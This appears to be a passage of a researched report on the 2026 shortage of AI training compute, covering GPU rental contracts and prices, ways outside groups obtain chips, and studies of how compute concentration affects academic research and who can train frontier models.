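Researchers inside the largest companies also had to compete for chips. Noam Shazeer, whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024, told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing in favour of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind until August 2026, was reportedly frustrated at how little computing went to long-term research. Free schemes such as the TPU Research Cloud depend heavily on capacity that a company's own teams and paying customers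 don't use, so a shortage inside Google probably reduces what it can lend to outsiders.

### Why providers prefer long contracts

A neocloud borrows most of the money for its GPUs, and lenders want evidence that it can repay them. With a five-year contract from a large customer as evidence, the neocloud can arrange a loan of the same length without worrying about what GPUs will rent for in year four. In July 2026 Nebius borrowed about $775 million against its installed GPUs and the payments its customers had promised.

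Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the contract with the neocloud and passes the computing capacity on to an AI company. The neocloud's lender then relies on the hyperscaler's credit, so the neocloud can borrow more cheaply. A university group or volunteer collective has no comparable company to sign for it.

Large contracts also take less work to sell. SemiAnalysis describes deals for 50 or 100 megawatts of computing, equivalent to about 24,000 or 48,000 GB300 GPUs. A provider would need at least 30 customers with 792 GPUs each to replace one 50-megawatt deal, and each customer would bring its own negotiations, credit check and technical problems.

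GPUs also sit idle between customers. If a provider needs two weeks to find and set up the next customer, it loses about 13% of its possible rental time with 90-day contracts and 4% with one-year contracts. This lost time matters most when demand is weak. In a shortage, the next customer is already waiting, so the loans are probably the more important reason.

Short contracts let a provider charge the next customer more when prices are rising. SemiAnalysis listed providers with short contracts among the main winners from the 2026 price rise. But many providers asked for longer contracts, which suggests that they valued a secure income more than the chance of a higher price, or doubted that the rise would last.

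The largest customers got more flexible terms than CoreWeave's smaller customers, who had to commit for three years. SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI business, rents GPUs to Anthropic and Google under contracts that they can cancel with 90 days' notice after an initial period, according to NOWnews' Taiwanese report *AI算力市場變天？*.

For a group that needs many GPUs for three months, a long minimum term costs far more than the higher hourly price. Under the minimum order reported at Microsoft, it would have to pay for:

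1,000 GPUs × 365 days × 24 hours = 8.76 million GPU-hours

At $4.08 an hour, that is $35.7 million. The group needs only 1.71 million of those hours, so it would pay about $21 for each hour it uses. A 30% advance payment would be $10.7 million, more than the entire run would cost if the group could rent by the month. A real one-year contract might have a lower hourly price, but even at half of $4.08, the group would pay two and a half times the spot cost of its run.

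It could try to sublet the GPUs for the other nine months. SemiAnalysis heard of tenants who did this in early 2026, when they could expect to find subtenants easily. But the group would need enough credit to sign the first contract, permission to sublet, and someone to look after the subtenants. It would also lose money if rents fell before it found any.

Long contracts keep older GPUs away from such groups too. Many AI companies renewed their H100 contracts when they ended, in some cases until 2028. In 2026 the leading companies kept their old chips while also using new ones, so outside groups could no longer expect to rent last-generation chips cheaply, as they reasonably could in 2024.

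### Ways around the queue

Some investors now rent GPUs for the companies they fund. Y Combinator opened a cluster for its start-ups in July 2026, in response to cases like that of the start-up that needed 120 GPUs. Other firms guarantee their companies' contracts with cloud providers, and General Catalyst was considering a shared pool of GPUs. Radical Ventures has a small team that tracks which GPUs are free, and the firm sometimes tells providers about a start-up before deciding to invest, so that capacity will be ready.

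A pool makes a long contract practical, because several companies can take turns on GPUs that none of them needs all year. But only companies the investor has chosen can use it, and investors choose companies they expect to make money. The Indian universities that share their few GPUs do the same thing on a much smaller scale. A comparable pool for open research would need a foundation or a state to sign the contract.

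Smaller neoclouds and brokers offer shorter terms. San Francisco Compute inspects data centres and rents out their GPUs. While looking for spare capacity in 2026, it found AI servers in what looked like a converted chicken coop. Such places can be adequate for adapting a small model but are riskier for a long pretraining run. The Journal reports that desperate start-ups signed with providers that had poor security or weak equipment. A cheap cluster that fails every few hours may not save money on a run that needs 792 GPUs to work in step for three months.

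Meta could become another supplier. In July 2026 it was building a cloud business to sell computing capacity it didn't need, according to Semafor's *Meta cashes in on its excesses* (2026). Its most likely customers are other large AI companies. Anthropic had already asked for capacity, but Meta had decided not to provide it for the time being.

Groups can avoid Nvidia by using Google's chips, called TPUs, but they can only partly avoid the shortage. TPUs need the same 3-nanometre wafers and the same kind of memory as Nvidia's newest GPUs, and Google's own services and Anthropic also need a great many of them. Google had always rented out its TPUs, but in late 2025 it began offering to sell them, and Meta would eventually buy billions of dollars' worth, according to Hindustan Times' *Neural Dispatch* (2025). These sales may even make things worse for small groups, since a TPU sold to Meta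 can't become spare capacity in Google's cloud.

A group can also ask a chip maker for help, or start from a model the chip maker has trained. Nvidia paid for part of Ai2's hardware, and it supports open models through its Nemotron family and its work with other AI developers in the Nemotron Coalition. Nvidia doesn't have to queue for its own chips, and more open models increase demand for the GPUs needed to run them.

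Outsiders can save a lot of money by building on Nvidia's published weights. Training Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the speed per GPU that Marin achieved, repeating that would take 3.9 million GPU-hours and cost $16 million at $4.08 an hour. But Nvidia decides how large the model is, what data it is trained on and when to replace it. A group that wants to study how pretraining works, or to train mainly on its own language, still needs a cluster.

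### Idle GPUs

Some companies argue that the world has plenty of GPUs but uses them badly. They usually cite a 2026 report by Cast AI, which found that 95% of the GPU capacity in about 23,000 corporate computing clusters went unused. TechRadar's *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle*, an opinion piece, uses this figure to argue for networks that connect idle GPUs with people who need them. Its author works for io.net, which runs such a network, and Cast AI sells software to reduce cloud waste.

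The figure could still be right despite their interest in it, but Cast AI has misread the market before. In October 2025 it expected GPU prices to fall sharply within a few quarters, according to Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse*. Prices began to rise almost immediately.

The figure also describes ordinary companies that rent servers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Many of them may keep a few GPUs ready for a service that people use only at certain hours. The figure is weak evidence about the clusters of AI companies, which account for a very large share of the market. And idle GPUs spread across thousands of companies can't replace a single cluster connected by a fast network, except in projects designed for scattered hardware, such as INTELLECT-2 and Agora.

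The shortage probably causes some of the waste. The Journal found companies signing for more computing than they needed because they feared they wouldn't get it later. This makes sense for each company but leaves less for everyone else. If companies are holding on to spare GPUs because of this fear, they should start to let them go once they expect supply to improve.

### Prices in December 2026

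Signs of this had appeared by early December. Brokers said some start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had committed to and didn't need, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. At one event for trading GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. The head of Featherless AI, a company that runs open models for customers, had just agreed to leases of three to five years on Blackwell GPUs at up to 20% below the average October price. An executive at another company said multi-year prices had recently fallen by 30 to 40%.

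Price indices show a smaller drop. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for B300s and GB300s fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for many of these contracts. Ornn's on-demand price for the B200 fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. It had risen 120% between January and the autumn, so after the fall it was still about twice its January level.

SpaceX made a larger cut around the end of November. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, citing a SemiAnalysis note, reports that the company lowered its hourly price for a Blackwell GPU from $15–$15.50 to $10–$12 for small, short-term customers. SpaceX was also looking for a new tenant for about 50,000 H200s that Anthropic reportedly did not plan to keep. According to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt*, the research firm New Street thought SpaceX was only bringing small customers closer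 to the rates that Anthropic and Google already paid, and did not see the cut as a collapse.

The table shows the cost of the 792-GPU run at several published rates. These rates cover different providers and terms, so they show what a group might have had to pay at each date but do not form a single price series.

| Date (2026) | Rate | Price per GPU-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Ornn spot price, Blackwell | $2.75 | $4.7 million |
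| April | Ornn spot price, Blackwell | $4.08 | $7.0 million |
| October | Nebius on-demand price, B200 | $8.50 | $14.5 million |
| Late November | SpaceX, small Blackwell clusters, after the cut | $10–12 | $17–21 million |

Some of those commenting on these prices have a financial interest in them. Musk said in early December that prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs where network speed matters little, and rising significantly for large blocks with good networks. SpaceX rents out large blocks, so it benefits if customers believe him, although he also said that it urgently wanted to rent GB300s itself. Ornn publishes prices but also arranges GPU rentals. Its competitor Silicon Data only sells data, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*. Investing.com's *Musk: Mietpreise für große KI-Chip-Cluster steigen kräftig* reports that SemiAnalysis says the November fall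 does not reflect weak demand.

All three index publishers described prices as fairly stable in early December, according to a TechCrunch report cited by the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. That would mean the brokers were seeing GPUs move from companies with too many to companies with too few. But the indices draw mostly on neoclouds, so they could miss a change at the hyperscalers, which dominate demand.

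Start-ups with surplus GPUs are a promising source of compute for an outside group. They are already paying for the chips, so they lose less by renting them out for three months than by leaving them idle, and they don't need the contract to secure a loan. But their clusters may not suit pretraining. A 792-GPU run is far below Musk's 5,000-GPU line but needs a fast network, so it may not get the full benefit of the lower prices.

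## How far compute concentrates capability: counts, surveys and arguments

The groups in the earlier cases all trained a model, so those cases can't show how common a lack of compute is. Since 2020, researchers have tried to find out by counting papers, models and chips across the field and by asking academics what hardware they have. They agree that compute is very unevenly distributed but disagree about how much this matters, partly because they measure different kinds of success.

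### Academia's shrinking share

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020), one of the first large counts, covers 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. Its dividing line is 2012, when a neural network trained on GPUs won ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in pictures, and demand for GPUs among AI researchers rose suddenly. Ahmed and Wahed used a technique called synthetic control to estimate, from conferences on other subjects, how many papers each group would have published at AI conferences without this change. The table shows the difference between the actual numbers and these estimates.

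| Group | Papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| Large technology firms | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5 |

The estimates capture everything that changed at AI conferences after 2012, of which compute was only one part. Neural networks also made large private datasets, and people who knew how to train on them, more valuable. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors whom large firms hired from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. To isolate the role of compute, they analysed the wording of the papers and found that large technology firms wrote more about neural networks than universities did. Either a shortage of GPUs or a shortage of staff at universities would explain this difference.

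Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, counted models instead of papers. They took 650 notable models, which were highly cited, historically important or the best at some task, and selected the quarter that used the most compute for their time. Academic laboratories made about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies working alone made 16 and universities working alone made one. Allen and Taufer report that industry made nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, and that Epoch AI found none from academia.

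A falling academic share doesn't mean that only companies can train large models. EleutherAI and Ai2 are neither companies nor universities, and BLOOM came from a collaboration. The share could also fall while the number of academic models rose, if the number of company models grew faster.

Besiroglu and colleagues also looked for a direct link between compute and academic participation in about 1.2 million publications from 25 subfields of machine learning. Where compute-related words in abstracts became 10% more common between 2012 and 2021, the share of papers by purely academic teams fell by 1.7%, and in language modelling it fell by 2.8%. This is a correlation, and they offer another possible explanation. Academics may see little scientific value in small improvements to well-explored methods, while companies can sell those improvements.

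Many academics began studying models that companies had released. At NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, the number of papers that used or studied Google's language model BERT more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65.

### How many GPUs academics have

In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 229 NLP researchers from universities and companies reported how many GPUs they could use. Sixty-two percent had fewer than eight. Fifteen people had access to 86% of the roughly 11,200 GPUs reported, though colleagues who share a cluster may have counted the same GPUs more than once.

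Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024 for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). A typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time. Of those surveyed, 85% had no budget for renting cloud GPUs, and 41% said their institution's cluster could not train one model across several servers. One respondent, at an American liberal arts college, had four gaming GPUs in a desktop computer, while another expected to share 10,000 data-centre GPUs with Switzerland's other universities. The sample is small, and people short of GPUs may have been more likely to respond.

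Khandelwal and colleagues then estimated how long such hardware would take to train EleutherAI's Pythia models. They timed a few training steps on different GPUs, tried various ways of saving time and memory, and calculated the time for a full training run. The table gives the results in days. The RTX 3090 is a gaming GPU.

| Model | 4 RTX 3090s | 4 A100s | 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 35 | 12 | 3 |
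| Pythia, 1 billion | 77 | 18 | 4 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 485 | 71 | 15 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 170 | 32 |

With default settings, the 1-billion-parameter model would have taken 41 days to train on four A100s, but better software cut this to 18 days. That is 72 GPU-days, compared with the 192 EleutherAI originally used (64 GPUs for three days).

This is encouraging for research on small models, but even at full speed, four A100s can do only about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations in 18 days, roughly what OpenAI needed to train GPT-2 in 2019.

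### Who owns the chips, and where they are

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An Epoch AI newsletter gives slightly lower figures of about two-thirds and 60%. The estimates draw on company disclosures and analysts' reports. Epoch AI compares chips by converting each into an equivalent number of H100s, based on its peak speed with 8-bit numbers. This method ignores differences in memory and networking.

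Epoch AI counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, so its ownership figures are a poor guide to who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from large cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

The world total has reached the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. The 38,000 GPUs in India's subsidy scheme would make up 0.2% of this if each were as fast as an H100. The Swiss supercomputer Alps accounts for about 0.05%.

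In the systems covered by *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), companies' share of computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public share fell. About 75% of the total was in the United States and 15% in China. Britain, Germany and Japan, which were once strong in supercomputing, had little. Because a researcher in Nairobi can rent a GPU in Virginia, the national percentages are a better measure of where chips are and which government can regulate them than of who can use them.

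The internet researcher Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues have mapped where cloud companies offer GPUs. According to *The Hidden Costs of AI* (Winsta, 2025), they divide the world into a "Compute North" with plenty of advanced GPUs, a "Compute South" with some, and "Compute Deserts" with almost none.

### Whether researchers feel short of compute

Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) surveyed American AI researchers for *Resource Democratization*, and most did not name compute as the main limit on their work. 90% said that talent or specialised knowledge had been very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute. Academics and industry researchers reported similar numbers of GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive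 projects, although the academics may have used slower GPUs.

This is useful evidence against the idea that every AI researcher is held back by a lack of GPUs, but it is weaker evidence about large language models. Gelles and colleagues ran the survey in mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released. They compiled lists of about 31,000 people and received 533 full or partial responses. Researchers also tend to choose projects that suit their hardware, as one respondent described doing. Someone who would have liked to train a large model in 2022 but never seriously considered it would not report compute as an obstacle.

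Among those surveyed, researchers who already used a lot of compute worried most about having enough in future, especially if they were academics. They were also more likely to call compute an important factor in leaving academia, so a shortage of GPUs may cause some of the shortage of talent at universities. Gelles and colleagues accept that compute limits progress on the largest models. They think this affects only a small minority of researchers, but that minority includes nearly everyone who might replicate a frontier model.

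### Compute and citations

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*) tested whether the papers with the most GPUs also collect most of the citations, using 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to extract the type and number of GPUs from each paper, then multiplied the number by the chip's peak speed.

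For papers from 2020 to 2023, the top 20% by this measure accounted for 84 to 90% of the reported computing power but only 27 to 32% of the citations. Among these papers, 14.5% were in the most-cited tenth for their conference and year, compared with 9.1% of the others. After adjusting for topic, conference, team size and similar factors, Chen and colleagues found that papers with ten times as much computing power ranked 3.5 percentage points higher by citations. Adding computing power to their statistical model explained less than half a percentage point more of the variation in rankings.

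Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a more noticeable link in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*. They studied 5,889 papers about large general-purpose models from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. Institutions with more computing power tended to receive more citations, and the link was stronger for total computing speed than for the number of GPUs. Hao and colleagues warn that reputation and professional networks probably influence both computing power and citations.

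The data in both studies are incomplete. Only 38.5% of the papers that Chen and colleagues collected gave both the type and the number of GPUs. Hao and colleagues also surveyed authors and found that 46% of the 140 papers they could check reported fewer GPUs than the authors had used. Neither study counts the compute behind commercial models that researchers use over the internet. A paper that relies entirely on GPT-4 may report no GPUs.

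Neither study can show what would happen if a group got more GPUs. Well-known teams may attract both hardware and citations, which would make compute look more useful than it is. But adjusting for topic could hide part of the effect of compute, which lets a group choose a popular topic that others lack the hardware to study.

Citations are also a very weak measure of who can train a frontier model. The median paper in the study by Hao and colleagues used four GPUs. Chen and colleagues found a median computing power of 1,248 teraFLOP/s for 2025, which equals four A100s. At 40% utilisation, four A100s would need 20 years to train GPT-3. Both studies therefore mostly compare small projects with somewhat larger ones. A group can write a widely cited paper by designing a test or finding a flaw in someone else's model without getting any closer to training its own. Leading companies publish little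 about their largest runs, so the data omit much of the most compute-intensive work.

### Funding and the choice of model

Who pays for the compute may also affect which models scientists use. In *Open Science, Closed Models*, Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) analysed 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 that cite at least one of 590 AI models. They recorded who funded each paper and whether its authors only mentioned a model, used it unchanged, or extended it, for example by fine-tuning.

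Publicly funded papers were 5 percentage points more likely to involve an open-weight model than papers without identifiable funding were. Privately funded papers showed no such difference, but they were the most likely to extend a model. Papers whose authors had received credits for a company's cloud or online models were 3.8 points less likely to use open-weight models, while those with donated hardware or supercomputer time were 1.1 points more likely to.

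Trišović and Sivaloganathan suggest that credits steer researchers towards closed models because researchers can spend credits only on one company's platform but can run whatever they choose on a donated GPU. Researchers who already want a closed model may just as easily apply for credits to use it. The result is also fragile. The estimate, based on 940 papers, halves after adjustment for model size and shrinks to a statistically insignificant 1.1 points among papers with complete data on the authors' countries.

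The geographical pattern is clearer. Among papers from the Global South that used or extended a model, the share whose model was available only through a company's online service rose from 0.4% in 2018–2022 to 10% in 2023–2025, the highest of any group. The share in China, which the study treats separately, was 3%. Scientists in poorer countries are adopting AI quickly, but a growing number depend on models they can't download and that a company can change or withdraw.

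### What it costs to keep up

The cost of the largest training runs has risen much faster than any university's budget. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final run has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also gives growth of about 3.5-fold a year. Both forecast that single runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. They probably draw on the same estimate, so they aren't independent evidence, but the rate is consistent with the earlier calculation, based on GPT-2, that the cost more than triples every year.

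At the same time, it keeps getting cheaper to match any particular model. For GPT-2, the cost fell about 2.5-fold a year. These two rates give a rough idea of how far behind a group with a given budget will be. A model from L years ago cost 3.5^L times less than today's frontier model, and matching it has since become 2.5^L times cheaper. The group can therefore afford to match it if:

budget = cost of today's frontier run ÷ (3.5 × 2.5)^L

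If a frontier run costs $1 billion, a group with $5 million has 1/200 of that, and its lag behind the frontier, L, is about 2.4 years. If its budget stays the same, it falls about seven months further behind every year. But the best model it can afford still improves each year by as much as the frontier does in five months. Optimists who cite improving cheap models and pessimists who cite a widening gap can therefore both be correct.

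The calculation is only as reliable as its two rates. The GPT-2 rate comes from a single small model that many people have worked hard to make cheaper to train, so it may not hold for large models. Both rates exclude the costs of staff and failed experiments, and the formula assumes the group knows how the older model was made.

*Sovereign by necessity?* similarly concludes that a determined state can always build last year's model. By the formula, that would cost about $114 million when a frontier run costs $1 billion. To keep pace with the frontier, the state would have to spend several times more each year, and it would also need know-how that it can't simply buy.

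*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) projects a much larger gap in costs. In its scenarios, a frontier run costs about $1.5 billion in 2026 and $18 billion to $38 billion in 2030, depending on how long the memory shortage lasts. The cost of training a model good enough for everyday work falls to around $5 million, so the ratio between the two grows from about 40 to between 3,600 and 7,400. Because these projections carry assumptions forward four years, the widening of the gap is more believable than the specific figures.

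### Whether scarce compute concentrates capability

Part of the case for concentration is a feedback loop described in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026). Companies with more compute train better models, which attract customers, and the revenue pays for the next generation of chips. If nothing else mattered, the companies with the most chips would have the best models, and newcomers could not enter the market.

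Companies that own more chips don't always build better models. Epoch AI tracks how the leading developers use compute, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists five: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle own far more chips than OpenAI or Anthropic but are not on the list. They can sell compute without being able to turn it into a leading model, which supports the view that talent and data matter as well. The gap in factual knowledge between Apertus and Llama 3.1 70B, which took almost the same compute to train, also supports this view.

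Talent and data can't replace compute. EleutherAI's skilled volunteers found this when they tried to replicate GPT-3, and Cottier's study ranked compute as the main obstacle. A group needs all three, and the shortage it notices first depends on what it already has.

A second objection is that outsiders don't need to train large models, because rich companies give them away. Hao and colleagues found that researchers most often used Meta's open-weight Llama models. DeepSeek says its own open-weight V4 is only three to six months behind the best closed models. Someone who downloads it gets a far more capable model than any university could have trained.

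Running a downloaded model still requires compute. The larger version of V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 800 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. That would fill the memory of ten H100s, more than twice as many GPUs as the typical academic in the 2024 survey could use. The developer also still makes the important decisions about training, even when the weights are open.

Bengio and colleagues describe the cost of replicating a frontier model as prohibitive, but they also write that distillation and training over scattered computers have made many projects less dependent on large central clusters. The two statements are compatible because distillation needs an existing teacher model, and Bengio and colleagues note that it therefore can't advance the frontier by itself.

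Their main example makes distillation look cheaper than it was. They describe DeepSeek-V3 as a smaller model that learned from R1 for about $10,000, and say that DeepSeek did not report what pretraining cost. But R1 is a further-trained version of V3 and is the same size. The $10,000 matches the cost of the 5,000 GPU-hours of V3's post-training. DeepSeek did report the cost of pretraining, which used more than 500 times as many GPU-hours.

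The most successful outside projects also depend on the large owners more than they appear to. EleutherAI and Marin, for example, relied on computing donated by Google, CoreWeave and the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive. Concentrated ownership therefore doesn't always shut outsiders out, but a few companies and their founders can influence which outsiders get to train a large model.

Scarce compute therefore concentrates the ability to create frontier models much more than the ability to use good ones. How much this matters depends on how long companies keep releasing strong open models. If they stopped, the best open models would soon be out of date, and few groups outside the industry could afford to train replacements.

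### Whether wider access would be good

Many people who worry about the compute divide care less about fairness to academics than about who checks the companies' work. Besiroglu and colleagues argue that universities are losing the ability to examine influential models critically. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* adds that academic freedom means little in practice if researchers can't reproduce or challenge what companies say about their systems.

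Wider access could also give more people influence over what gets built. Besiroglu and colleagues want public compute to support work that companies neglect because it earns little, such as models for tropical diseases or for languages with few speakers. The Swiss and Indian programmes are partly based on this reasoning.

But wider access to compute also raises the risk that more people could build something dangerous. *Democratising AI* (2023) points out that limiting compute is one way to stop malicious people from building or modifying powerful models, and recommends weighing the risks and benefits before giving anyone a large amount. Bengio and colleagues warn that distillation can speed up the spread of advanced capabilities, even from closed models. If only five companies can train a frontier model, a government has fewer places to inspect and regulate than if five hundred can.

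This objection applies more to publishing the strongest models than to giving researchers compute. A university with a few thousand GPU-hours can't train a model close to the frontier, and whoever grants the hours can ask what they are for and end the project. Once a company has published a model's weights, nobody can take them back, and fine-tuning the model for a harmful purpose takes little compute. EleutherAI's argument that those most able to do harm already had better models was reasonable for a model weaker than GPT-3, but it weakens as open models approach the frontier.

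As a compromise, Besiroglu and colleagues propose that governments provide more compute but give priority to research on safety, security and how models work internally. Companies would let outsiders study closed models under agreed conditions, and independent auditors would test the models. This would allow some scrutiny without distributing the models, but the companies would still have a say in who can study them and what they can examine.

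Chesterman and Loy (2026) go further in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that universities should not try to compete at the frontier. They think universities should judge the quality of research, track where knowledge comes from and act as a counterweight to private interests. This would cost far less than a frontier training run, and it suits universities' strengths.

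But researchers can answer some questions about a model only by training one. To find out whether a type of text in the training data makes a model less truthful, for example, they have to train similar models with and without it. Small models are often enough for a first answer. To check whether it holds at a larger scale, researchers outside the companies need occasional access to a large cluster, or a developer that publishes its data and checkpoints, as Ai2 and Marin do.
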